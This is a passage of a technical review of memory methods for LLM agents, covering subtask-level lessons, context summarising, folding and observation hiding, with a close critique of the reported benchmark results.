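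An issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, illustrates the search. Multiplying a polynomial by x gave the right result, but multiplying x by the polynomial did not. The agent without memory kept exploring the general multiplication code. The agent with whole-task memory received lessons about handling parameters and testing edge cases, which didn't help either.

With the subtask memory, the agent retrieved a lesson about this exact pattern while analyzing the bug. The lesson was to look for a missing "reflected" method when a × b works but b × a fails. Python calls this method when the special object is on the right. For the edit, the agent retrieved advice to have the reflected method reuse the existing multiplication, and it then fixed the bug. Shen and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the memory helps.

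### Results with four models

Shen and colleagues compared the method with the same agent without memory and with their own reproduction of ReasoningBank, which retrieves lessons by whole task. Each memory started empty and grew as the agent worked through the 500 issues. They ran everything three times, shuffling the issues each time. The table shows the average percentage of issues solved and the standard deviation across runs:

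| Backbone model | No memory | Whole-task memory | Subtask memory | Gain over no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3 ± 0.8 | 37.8 ± 2.0 | 41.9 ± 1.2 | +5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 ± 1.2 | 55.1 ± 1.5 | 60.3 ± 1.3 | +6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2 ± 0.7 | 51.1 ± 2.3 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | +3.9 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 63.5 ± 0.8 | 63.3 ± 0.8 | 65.8 ± 0.9 | +2.3 |

The gains are larger than the variation between runs. The smallest, on Claude 4.0 Sonnet, is roughly three times the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is about 0.7 points. Steps spent writing lessons counted towards the agent's step limit, so subtask memory did not give it extra steps.

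Whole-task memory helped the Gemini models a little and the Claude models not at all. Subtask memory scored 2.5 to 5.2 points higher than whole-task memory. Some of that difference could come from more frequent advice, because the agent with subtask memory received a new lesson at every subtask, while whole-task memory is searched using the whole issue.

### What the category filter adds

To separate the causes, Shen and colleagues tested reduced versions of the method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

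| Version | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2% |
| Four-stage prompt, no memory | 53.2% |
| Memory of raw trajectories instead of lessons | 53.4% |
| Memory of lessons, no category filter | 53.8% |
| Full method | 56.1% |

Asking the agent to work in four stages accounts for one point of the gain. Shen and colleagues conclude that the stored experience is the decisive factor, but their table shows that nearly all of its benefit appeared only when the agent received a short lesson filtered to the right category. Unfiltered lessons scored 0.6 points higher than the four-stage prompt alone, or three issues out of 500, and raw trajectories scored 0.2 points higher.

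This is better evidence for sorting by stage than the HMT ablations, because the unfiltered version differs from the full method in only one way. But their scores differ by just 2.3 points, and Shen and colleagues report no spread for the reduced versions. If each reduced version ran once and varied as much as the full method, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

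The design may also exaggerate the filter's value. The system retrieves only one lesson, so a lesson from the wrong category leaves no room for the right one. Shen and colleagues did not test a flat search that returned three lessons, which might have included the right one, or adding the category's name to the description, which might have had much the same effect as the filter.

The low score for raw trajectories fits other evidence from coding. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose memory systems on 111 coding tasks, includes a bug in the network library aiohttp that one model fixed in all four attempts without memory. The same model failed all four attempts when given a 334-line record of work on another issue, while a one-line record from a different memory system did no harm.

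### Larger gains on long and late tasks

Shen and colleagues divided the issues in one run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet into three groups by how many steps the agent took without memory. In the shortest group, up to 18 steps, subtask memory raised the success rate by 1.8 percentage points, or three more issues out of 166. In the longest group, over 28 steps, it raised the rate by 8.7 points, from 35.5% to 44.2%, or 15 more issues out of 172.

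Long tasks have more room for improvement and more subtasks in which a lesson could help. But the grouping itself probably inflates the gain, because an agent that happens to make a mistake tends to have a long run and then fail, and it would solve some of the same issues on a second try even without memory. A second run without memory, using the same groups, would show how many. If chance explained the whole pattern, success on short tasks would have fallen. It didn't, so the memory probably did help more on long tasks.

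The benefit also took time to appear. Over the first 200 issues, the agent with memory did slightly worse than the one without. It solved three more than the other agent in the next 100 issues, nine more in the 100 after that, and ten more in the last 100. A team with only a few dozen past tasks might therefore see no improvement. Many of the lessons were also specialised. Of the 797 that the agent retrieved, about half were used only once.

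The random order of the issues could make the memory look more useful than it would be in practice, because an agent may learn from a bug that programmers fixed in 2021 and apply the lesson to one from 2018 in the same project. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent learn only from earlier work. Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that an agent with open web access and no memory solved 93% of 344 SWE-bench Verified tasks, often by finding the published fix, and 73% when they blocked such sources. Shen and colleagues gave all versions of their agent the same environment, which keeps the comparison fair, but they don't describe blocking the web. Models may also remember the fixes from training, which *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines for this benchmark.

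### Stronger models and other kinds of work

The smallest gain was on Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, and much stronger ones have since appeared. A later experiment suggests that the gain could become a loss. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) turned each past bug fix into a document of about 270 tokens under four headings: localise, understand, fix and verify. These stages resemble Shen and colleagues' categories, but the agent receives the whole document at the start instead of searching by stage. If its attempt fails a test, it also sees the earlier edits once.

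Over three runs of 99 tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 24.9% to 27.6%. Twenty attempts succeeded only with memory and 12 only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). In single runs with other models, the two strongest did worse with every form of the memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Supplying the document from the most relevant past task did not prevent the losses. The researchers suggest that a strong model can already find the bug and that the document displaces its own reasoning.

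The results of *VibeMemBench* support the same conclusion. In 64 cases, the same record helped one model and hurt another. In 61 of them, the model that gained was the one that had done worse without memory. When a model already solves a task every time, memory can't raise its success rate but can lower it. None of the four memory systems in that test stores lessons by subtask, so the results don't show how well Shen and colleagues' method would do. Singh (2026) includes a memory inspired by theirs in *DreamBench-SWE* but describes it as a substitute, not a reimplementation.

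A category filter also can't prevent every misuse of a lesson. *MemDev-Bench* examined 115 failures in which memory had visibly misled the agent. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after finding the right file. A filter can keep an editing lesson out of the analysis stage, but an agent in the editing stage can still apply a suitable lesson to the wrong function.

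The four categories suit bug fixing. With a request for a new feature, the agent has nothing to reproduce, and booking a flight has no obvious editing or verifying stage. Even for bugs, the categories overlap. A lesson on how to trigger a fault is stored under "reproduce", but it could be just as useful when the agent checks its fix, and the filter would hide it at that stage. More general work needs either new categories or a way to find the stages automatically.

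### Tips for tasks in everyday apps

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, used a language model to find the subtasks. They tested their method on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, that the agent controls through APIs, the commands an app offers to other software. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios, with 168 tasks in its normal test set. A scenario usually contains three variants of one task. The task completion metric counts each variant separately, while scenario completion requires the agent to succeed at all of them.

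The memory stores tips, which are short instructions about what worked, how to recover from an error or how to save steps. At the task level, the model draws tips from a whole trajectory. At the subtask level, it cuts the trajectory into parts and writes two to four tips for each. For the request "Name the artist most recommended to me on Spotify", the parts might be finding the right APIs, logging in, fetching the songs page by page and counting the artists. Tips on logging in can later help with a phone alarm task, which has little else in common with the Spotify one. The system removes names and other specifics from the subtask descriptions, groups similar subtasks and merges their tips.

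Fang and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting tips for a new task. One uses embedding similarity with a minimum score. The other uses a language model to identify the app and type of task, filter the tips accordingly and favour those with high priority. With both methods, the agent receives all its tips before it starts, so even the subtask tips are not matched to its current subtask, unlike in Shen and colleagues' system. The study therefore tests the size of the stored unit but not filtering by stage.

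The agent and the memory both used GPT-4.1. The table shows the results on the test tasks, with the number of tasks and scenarios worked out from the percentages:

| Tips from | Selection | Tasks completed (of 168) | Scenarios completed (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 69.6% (117) | 50.0% (28) |
| Whole tasks | Similarity ≥ 0.5, top three matches | 66.7% (112) | 48.2% (27) |
| Whole tasks | Similarity ≥ 0.5 | 70.2% (118) | 57.1% (32) |
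| Whole tasks | Similarity ≥ 0.6 | 72.0% (121) | 62.5% (35) |
| Subtasks | Similarity ≥ 0.6 | 73.8% (124) | 57.1% (32) |
| Subtasks | Language model | 73.2% (123) | 64.3% (36) |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the size of the memory unit drives task completion and the selection method drives scenario completion. With the same similarity threshold, the agent completed three more tasks but three fewer scenarios when memory was stored by subtask instead of by whole task. When a language model selected memories instead of a similarity measure, the agent completed one fewer task and four more scenarios.

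In these results, how tips were selected mattered more than whether they covered subtasks or whole tasks. With whole-task tips alone, scenario completion ranged from 27 to 35 depending on the similarity setting, a wider range than any change of unit produced. The strictest setting did worse than no memory. But the table has no result for whole-task tips selected by a language model, so it can't show whether subtask tips are needed for the best score. Fang and colleagues also say they gave the agent five tips under both selection methods, but then describe the similarity search with a setting of 0.6 as having no such limit, so the two methods may have supplied different amounts of advice.

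The differences are also small for single runs. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, a later paper from the same IBM group, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) compared identical runs of another model on the same test set. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between runs, but the total number completed hardly changed. The group now treats differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise. By that standard, neither the size of the unit nor the selection method had a measurable effect on task completion.

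The gain of eight scenarios from no memory to the best version is harder to dismiss. The largest relative gain was on the hardest tasks, where the agent completed ten of 21 scenarios instead of four, a 149% increase. It completed only three more tasks there, 37 instead of 34 out of 63, but more of its successes fell within the same scenarios. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that tips make the agent more consistent across variants. In the later paper, GPT-4.1 in IBM's own agent gained much less. Averaged over three trials, task completion rose from 71.0% to 72.4% and scenario completion from 54.8% to 58.9%.

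### How many lessons to supply

Jayaram and colleagues' results also raise the question of whether a small memory needs to be searched. They gave each model different numbers of guidelines, which are lessons merged from its own past runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without memory, 85.7% with the 47 guidelines that had come up at least twice, and 89.3% with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% without memory and did best with about 29 selected guidelines, completing 55.4% compared with 51.2% with all 199.

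If a model can ignore irrelevant advice, leaving out a useful lesson may do more harm than including a useless one. However, DeepSeek used 78% more tokens per task when given every lesson, and a memory larger than the context window can't be supplied in full. The weaker model benefits from selection even when the memory is much smaller than the context window.

One of the most frequently supported guidelines, to keep fetching pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit, was wrong. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously solved. Sorting guidelines by subtask would not have helped, because this one matched the agent's subtask. The researchers corrected it by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page is empty.

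### Subgoals on a phone screen

*Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (Luo, Beechey and colleagues, 2026) compares the same subtask entries in a flat and an organised store, which neither AppWorld study does. Its agent operates Android apps from screenshots. The memory is a graph in which nodes are known screens and links are attempted subgoals, such as opening a search bar and submitting a query. The system finds the stored screen most similar to the current one and shows the agent what earlier attempts did from there and whether they worked.

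| Stored unit | Organisation | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 34.2% |
| Subgoal | Flat list | 30.8% |
| Whole task | Graph | 36.8% |
| Single action | Graph | 38.5% |
| Subgoal | Graph | 45.3% |

Subgoals helped only when the graph tied them to a screen, much as Shen and colleagues' lessons helped only with the category filter. However, the experiment covered only 13 tasks, and the percentages correspond to 117 attempts, or nine per task. The best version succeeded on 13 more attempts than the agent without memory, which could come from improvement on just two tasks. Luo and colleagues also don't explain how the flat version searches its list. If it ignores the current screen, the graph version's advantage may come more from looking at the screen than from using a graph.

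## Subgoal-based memory within a single long task

An agent also has to manage the history of its current task. Halfway through a booking, for example, it can keep every page it has seen, hide the old ones, or replace old steps with a summary. HiAgent, Context-Folding and MAGE all write a summary when the agent finishes a subgoal, so the details of the current subgoal stay in the context. In their developers' tests, these systems mostly matched or beat agents that kept the full history, but none of those tests included the simplest alternative, hiding old observations. In other experiments, hiding old observations worked about as well as summarising for coding and gave most of the benefit of memory on web tasks.

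### HiAgent keeps full detail for one subgoal at a time

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HIAGENT*, described one of the first systems of this kind, which they published at a conference in 2025. The agent works as follows:

1. The model states a subgoal.
2. It acts towards the subgoal, and every action and observation stays in the context.
3. When it judges that the subgoal is complete, a language model writes a one-line summary of what happened and whether the agent met the subgoal.
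4. The summary replaces the detailed steps, and the model states the next subgoal.

While the agent is working on subgoal n, its working memory is

m<sub>t</sub> = (g<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>, …, g<sub>n−1</sub>, s<sub>n−1</sub>, g<sub>n</sub>, a<sub>n0</sub>, o<sub>n1</sub>, …)

where each g is a subgoal, each s is the summary of a finished one, and a and o are the actions and observations of the current one. The model can also call a function that brings back the full steps of an earlier subgoal, for instance to find out why it failed.

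One of the test environments, Tyreworld, simulates changing a car tyre in text. The agent has to inflate and fit the spare wheel and put the old one in the boot. In the table below, the subgoals are invented but the actions follow Tyreworld's rules:

| Moment | Finished subgoals in the context | Current subgoal in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the tools | None | *Get the tools and the spare*: opened the boot; fetched the wrench |
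| Removing the old wheel | *Get the tools and the spare*: done, the agent has the tools and the spare | *Take off the old wheel*: loosened the nuts; jacked up the hub |
| Inflating the spare | *Get the tools and the spare*, recalled in full: opened the boot; fetched the wrench, the jack and the spare. *Take off the old wheel*: done, the old wheel is in the boot | *Fit the spare*: tried to inflate the spare, but the action was not valid |

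At the third moment, the agent can't inflate the wheel, and the summary doesn't show why because it only mentions "the tools". The agent retrieves the original steps, which show that it never fetched the pump.

Hu, Chen and colleagues compared HiAgent with an agent that kept its full history. Both used GPT-4 Turbo and had at most 30 steps per task:

| Environment | Success, full history | Success, HiAgent | Average steps | HiAgent's context length, relative to full history |
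|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30% | 60% | 25.0 → 18.6 | 67% |
| Gripper (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 50% | 25.2 → 24.8 | 50% |
| Tyreworld | 10% | 60% | 28.4 → 19.0 | 74% |
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 10% | 30% | 26.9 → 24.5 | 67% |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 5% | 10% | 26.6 → 26.2 | 67% |
| Average | 21% | 42% | 26.4 → 22.6 | 65% |

HiAgent doubled average success, and Tyreworld alone accounts for nearly half of the gain. HiAgent also attempted fewer impossible actions late in a task. In Blocksworld, fewer than 10% of the full-history agent's actions were executable after step 20, while HiAgent's share stayed above 80%.

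Part of the gain came from planning in subgoals rather than from memory. On Tyreworld, an agent that stated subgoals but kept its full history succeeded at 40% of tasks, so planning in subgoals accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained and hiding finished steps for the other 20. Without the recall function, HiAgent's success fell from 60% to 50%. When each subgoal's last observation replaced its summary, success fell to 30%, below the 40% of the agent that kept its full history, so the content of the summary matters a great deal.

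These ablations cover only Tyreworld, where every success rate is a multiple of 10%. If that is because Tyreworld has ten tasks, the 20-point effect of hiding finished steps is a difference of only two tasks. The experiment also used GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models, and agents now often take many more than 30 steps.

### Context-Folding trains the agent to branch and return

HiAgent relies on prompts, whereas Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained a model to manage its own history with two extra tools. The first, "branch", opens a separate stretch of work with its own instructions. While in a branch, the agent can see the main thread but can't open further branches. The second, "return", ends the branch and sends a short result to the main thread. The software then removes the steps between the two calls.

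An agent planning a trip could open a branch to compare flights, read 20 pages of results and return only the best fare and its departure time. Because folding removes text from the end of the context, the model can reuse its stored computations for everything before the branch. If a summary rewrites earlier text, the model can't reuse most of those computations.

Without special training, the agent often did long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next one in the same branch. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to correct this. The model makes eight attempts at each training task, and an attempt i gets a reward R<sub>i</sub> of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training signal for token t in that attempt, called its advantage, is

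A<sub>i,t</sub> = (clip(R<sub>i</sub> + Q<sub>i,t</sub>, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards, and "clip" keeps the adjusted reward between 0 and 1. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Q is usually 0, but it becomes a penalty in three cases:

- −1 for text in the main thread when the thread fills more than half of the context limit, except in turns that open a branch
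- −0.2 for text in a branch if GPT-5-nano judges that the agent strayed from the subtask
- −1 for a turn with a failed tool call

Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, so the mean and standard deviation of their rewards are both 0.5. Text in a successful attempt normally has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. The advantage drops to 0.6 in a branch that strayed and to −1 in an overlong main thread, the same as in a failed attempt. The penalties have no effect on failed attempts because the adjusted reward can't go below 0.

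Sun and colleagues used the open model Seed-OSS-36B and tested it on two benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus asks hard questions, such as identifying a musician from scattered clues, that the agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. The other benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. In the table, "standard training" is the same reinforcement learning without the penalties:

| Agent | Context limit (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus, 150 questions | SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues |
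|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 327,680 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Full history, standard training | 327,680 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, standard training | 32,768 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, untrained | 32,768 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, standard training | 32,768 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, training with penalties | 32,768 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

With a context limit one tenth the size, the trained folding agent did at least as well as the full-history agent, but the evidence that it did better is weaker. On the 150 research questions, it led the full-history agent by 8.0 points and the summary agent by 9.3. Each difference has a standard error of nearly six points, so chance could explain both leads. On the coding tasks, it led the full-history agent by only three issues out of 500. Under standard training, folding led summaries by 4.0 points on research and 1.4 on coding.

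The tenfold reduction applies to the context the model reads at any one time, not to the total text it processes. On BrowseComp-Plus, the folding agent's main thread averaged 7,752 tokens, although the whole run exceeded 100,000. In one search for a research publication, it used four branches to reduce 107,000 tokens to 6,000. The agent could process ten contexts' worth of text, and on coding tasks it made an average of 96.5 tool calls, compared with 55.4 for the trained full-history agent. Some of its success may come from this extra work, which a small active context makes practical.

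The choice of model mattered more than the form of memory. GPT-5 with its full history scored 79.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

### MAGE lets the agent go back

Folding and HiAgent shorten the history, but neither gives the agent a way to abandon a faulty stretch of work and resume from an earlier point. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, built this into a system called MAGE. Its memory is a tree with two layers. The lower layer records each action and observation, and the upper layer holds a summary of each completed subgoal. Four operations maintain it:

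- *Grow* adds each new step to the lower layer.
- *Compress* summarises the steps since the last summary when the agent completes a subgoal, or earlier if they become too long.
- *Maintain* has a language model check the new summary against the original steps and the task.
- *Revise* returns to an earlier subgoal boundary if the check fails or the agent notices a mistake, and starts a new branch from there.

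The agent sees the summaries on its current path, the recent steps in full, and hints about branches it has already tried. A failed branch stays in the tree, but its steps are removed from the context. The published algorithm restores only the memory and has no step for undoing actions in the environment, so an agent that had bought a ticket for the wrong flight would still have it after the memory was restored.

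Chen, Lai and colleagues tested MAGE on MemoryArena, where later parts of a task depend on earlier ones. In one shopping task, the agent had bought red food colouring and now needed cake sprinkles. Under the rules, red goes with gold and must not go with silver. A flat memory called SimpleMem retrieved entries about frosting and about a "Mermaid" cake mix the agent had looked at. The agent guessed from these that its last purchase was blue and bought sprinkles containing silver. MAGE listed the three actual purchases in order, and the agent bought gold sprinkles.

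The table compares MAGE with an agent that kept its full history and with the best of six other retrieval and memory systems in each category. All used Qwen3.6-27B:

| Tasks | Full history | Best other system | MAGE | MAGE's token use, compared with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (150) | 33.3% | 20.7% | 39.3% | −34% |
| Group travel (270) | 5.2% | 9.6% | 15.2% | −38% |
| Web search (221) | 48.4% | 42.1% | 56.6% | −71% |
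| Maths (40) | 40.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% | −33% (with physics) |
| Physics (20) | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | −33% (with maths) |

MAGE's ten-point gain over full history on travel planning is about four times its standard error. The gains on shopping and web search are each less than twice their standard errors, but MAGE also beat full history on shopping with two other models, by 8.0 and 6.7 points. On maths and physics, where each proof states clearly which earlier results it needs, MAGE made little or no difference.

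Removing Revise lowered success by 4.0 points on shopping and 5.2 on travel, or 6 and 14 tasks respectively. Removing Compress lowered it by 7.3 and 6.7 points, so shortening the history helped at least as much as being able to go back. The other systems in the comparison mostly retrieve entries by similarity, and one, ReasoningBank, was designed to carry lessons between tasks. Comparing the tree with a plain list of subgoal summaries, like HiAgent's, would have been a harder test.

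### Hiding old observations often works as well

Most of an agent's history consists of observations from its environment, such as pages, files and test logs. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. They tested a simple rule that keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces every observation older than ten turns with a short placeholder marking the omission. This requires no subgoals or extra model calls.

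They compared hidden observations with summaries on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The summarising agent condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten in full:

| Model | Full history | Old observations hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
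| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

The 95% intervals are roughly ±3 to ±4 points, so the two methods are practically equal in four of the five rows, and hiding did better in the fifth. Hiding also cut the cost per issue by half or slightly more in every row except Qwen3-32B with thinking, where it saved 10%. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces success, but they mark both losses with the thinking version of Gemini as significant in their own results. With that model, shortening the history saved money, but the agent solved fewer issues.

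Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking disabled took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with hidden observations. The researchers suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. With Qwen3-32B, hiding observations lengthened the runs instead.

This is a good argument against summarising by default, but it doesn't show whether subgoal summaries are worthwhile, because the summariser ran on a fixed schedule that ignored subgoals. Hiding also suits coding particularly well, since tool output is long and the agent can reopen files. Even in coding, the number of turns kept visible needs tuning to the agent framework. Ten turns worked in one framework but made another much worse, and the second needed 58 turns to match its results with summaries.

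Web tasks provide similar evidence. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, trained a small model to rewrite the agent's working memory after every step. Their "full context" baseline keeps the agent's history but replaces old pages with placeholders, so it is close to Lindenbauer and colleagues' rule. On WebArena with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent succeeded at 20.0% of tasks when it saw only the current page, 36.4% with that baseline, and 41.2% with the trained model. The simple method therefore provided about three quarters of the total gain.

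The percentages fit a set of 165 tasks, so the trained model added eight successes, which could be due to chance. Seven of them were on the map site, where the agent has to remember places and distances from pages it no longer sees. Hiding pages evidently works poorly when a task depends on facts the agent read earlier but did not write down.

Even deleting the oldest steps can work. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that deletion matched or slightly beat summaries on AppWorld when the context was limited to between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest limit, scoring 72.8% to deletion's 42.2%. Both methods scored lower than keeping the full history. In AppWorld, an agent that has lost a fact can query the app again, unlike in Mittal's experiments, where truncation removed results the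 model needed.

### AdaCoM and the trade-off between fidelity and reliability

*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* presents AdaCoM, a small separate model that edits the history before each of the agent's steps, instead of applying the same fixed rule to all agents. AdaCoM can rewrite, merge or delete any message, or leave the history as it is. It is trained by reinforcement learning on whether the agent gets the right answer, while the agent itself stays unchanged.

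The paper reports a separately trained manager for each of four agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, with the agents in order of their full-history scores. The last column gives the average context length after AdaCoM's edits:

| Agent | Full history | Trained summariser | AdaCoM | Tokens kept by AdaCoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 1,900 |
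| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 5,200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 7,000 |

The manager learned to keep more of the history for agents that performed better with their full history. It condensed the history at almost every step for DeepSeek and Kimi, the two weaker agents, while for Qwen and GLM it let search results accumulate and occasionally pruned them in batches. A manager that always summarised helped DeepSeek and Kimi most and made GLM worse.

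The paper calls this the fidelity–reliability trade-off. Fidelity means keeping the original evidence, including details that may matter later, and reliability means keeping the context short enough for the agent to reason well. An agent that handles long contexts well can keep more evidence before its reasoning suffers, so if it summarises early, it loses details for little benefit.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Four agents would fall into this exact order by chance one time in 24. In addition, the paper measures an agent's strength by its score with its full history, so the finding partly restates that agents that handle long histories well benefit from keeping more of them. Swapping managers between agents gave some further support. GLM gained little from managers trained for the other agents, because those managers cut too much, and agents generally did best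 with a manager trained for an agent of similar strength. The paper didn't extensively test the strongest closed models, because a small manager might not preserve enough detail for them.

A capable agent may not need a separate manager. Qwen3-Max scored 37.3% when it pruned its own history with a tool, slightly more than with AdaCoM. But GLM fell to 11.6% when it had to write its own running summary at every step.

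### What a wrong summary costs

All the summarising methods share a risk, because once a summary replaces the original steps, the agent acts on whatever the summary contains. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the same point with only the summary.

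The agent now completed 56.7% of these tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5. Bad summaries don't explain every failure, since the agent had only as many actions left as the successful run had used and could fail by taking a slightly slower route. But this limit was the same for all 12 models, so the spread from 46.0% to 68.5% suggests that summary quality matters. *CompactionRL* (2026) also reports large differences in success on coding tasks when only the summarising model changes, and it trains the model to write summaries and do the task together.

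The cost depended on where the agent's progress was stored:

| Point at which the summary replaced the history | Search tasks completed | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's edits remain in the files, so late in a task much of the work survives a poor summary. At the 25% point, the agent did slightly better with no summary (66.7%). A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so a later summary can lose more of them. An agent booking a flight makes both kinds of progress, since the destination stays in the form but the fares it compared on other sites are lost unless the summary includes them.

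Chen, Chen and colleagues found that summaries commonly caused failure in two ways. When a summary left something out, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of actions. When it presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop too early with a wrong answer. The second error is harder to notice, because an agent that reads "the morning flight is sold out" instead of "the morning flight may be sold out" has no reason to check.

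The summariser's plans can cause a similar problem. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines 29 summarising prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps. The agent later can't tell these from facts that the environment established. The paper's remedy is to check each summary entry against the original tool outputs and remove any that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations.

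An agent can lose track of its progress when it works from a summary, even if the summary has the right facts. Min and colleagues restored the same AppWorld state twice and let the agent continue, once with its recent steps in full and once with a summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or failed in about 11 more of every 100 continuations, and the agent soon repeated more calls it had already made. In a separate test, after a task was finished, the agent stopped in 66.6% of samples with its full history but in only 44.6% with a summary under a 2,000-token limit. An agent that doesn't stop after completing a booking could submit the payment again.

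The three subgoal systems differ in how they handle such errors. HiAgent lets the agent recall the original steps, but the agent first has to notice that something is missing. MAGE checks each summary before the agent relies on it, and removing this check lowered its success by 6.7 points on shopping and 5.2 on travel. Context-Folding has no tool for reopening a finished branch, so if the returned message leaves out a fare, the agent has to search for it again.

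## Web-agent memory retested with repeated runs and equal budgets

Most tests of experience memory in web agents run each agent once, keep the benchmark's task order and don't count the tokens the memory uses. In 2026, two groups changed these conditions when testing Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores routines, and ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons. Neither group found a reliable overall gain on WebArena over an agent without memory.

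### Three runs instead of one

Ye and colleagues tested both memories on WebArena and two other benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 web tasks that require the agent to understand images, and SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini drove the agent and wrote the memories. After each task, the system told the memory writer whether the agent had really succeeded, an advantage it wouldn't have with real users. The table shows average task success over three runs in the default order:

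| Memory | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| AWM | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena is 1.5 points, or about 12 tasks. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With three more runs of each agent, the average was 55.6% with ReasoningBank and 54.2% without it, and p fell to 0.07, so ReasoningBank may give a small real gain.

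The effect also varied widely between sites. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank raised success by 7.0 points on the shopping site and 5.4 on GitLab, but lowered it by 4.6 on maps and 6.2 on tasks that span several sites.

Ye and colleagues attribute the small gains to a stronger starting agent, and their runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro support this. In the original test, which left out map tasks, ReasoningBank raised that model's score from 46.7% to 53.9%. Excluding map tasks, the new scores are about 51% without memory and 53% with it. The scores with memory are nearly the same in both studies, but with the newer software the agent scored almost as high without memory.

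Synapse, the oldest of these memories, stores whole trajectories. The retest included it only on SCUBA, where it did better than the other memories and raised success from 29.7% to 33.2%, or by about nine tasks. A flat memory can therefore still help a current agent in some software.

### How much results vary between runs

The memory-free agent solved 65.4% of WebArena tasks in at least one of its three runs but only 43.3% in all three. About 180 of the 812 tasks therefore changed outcome from run to run, though most of these changes cancel out in the total number of tasks solved.

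They may cancel out less when the agent has an online memory, because a lucky success or an unlucky failure early on leaves a lesson that affects later tasks. On GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both memories and all parts of the three benchmarks, the spread grew in 17 of 24 comparisons.

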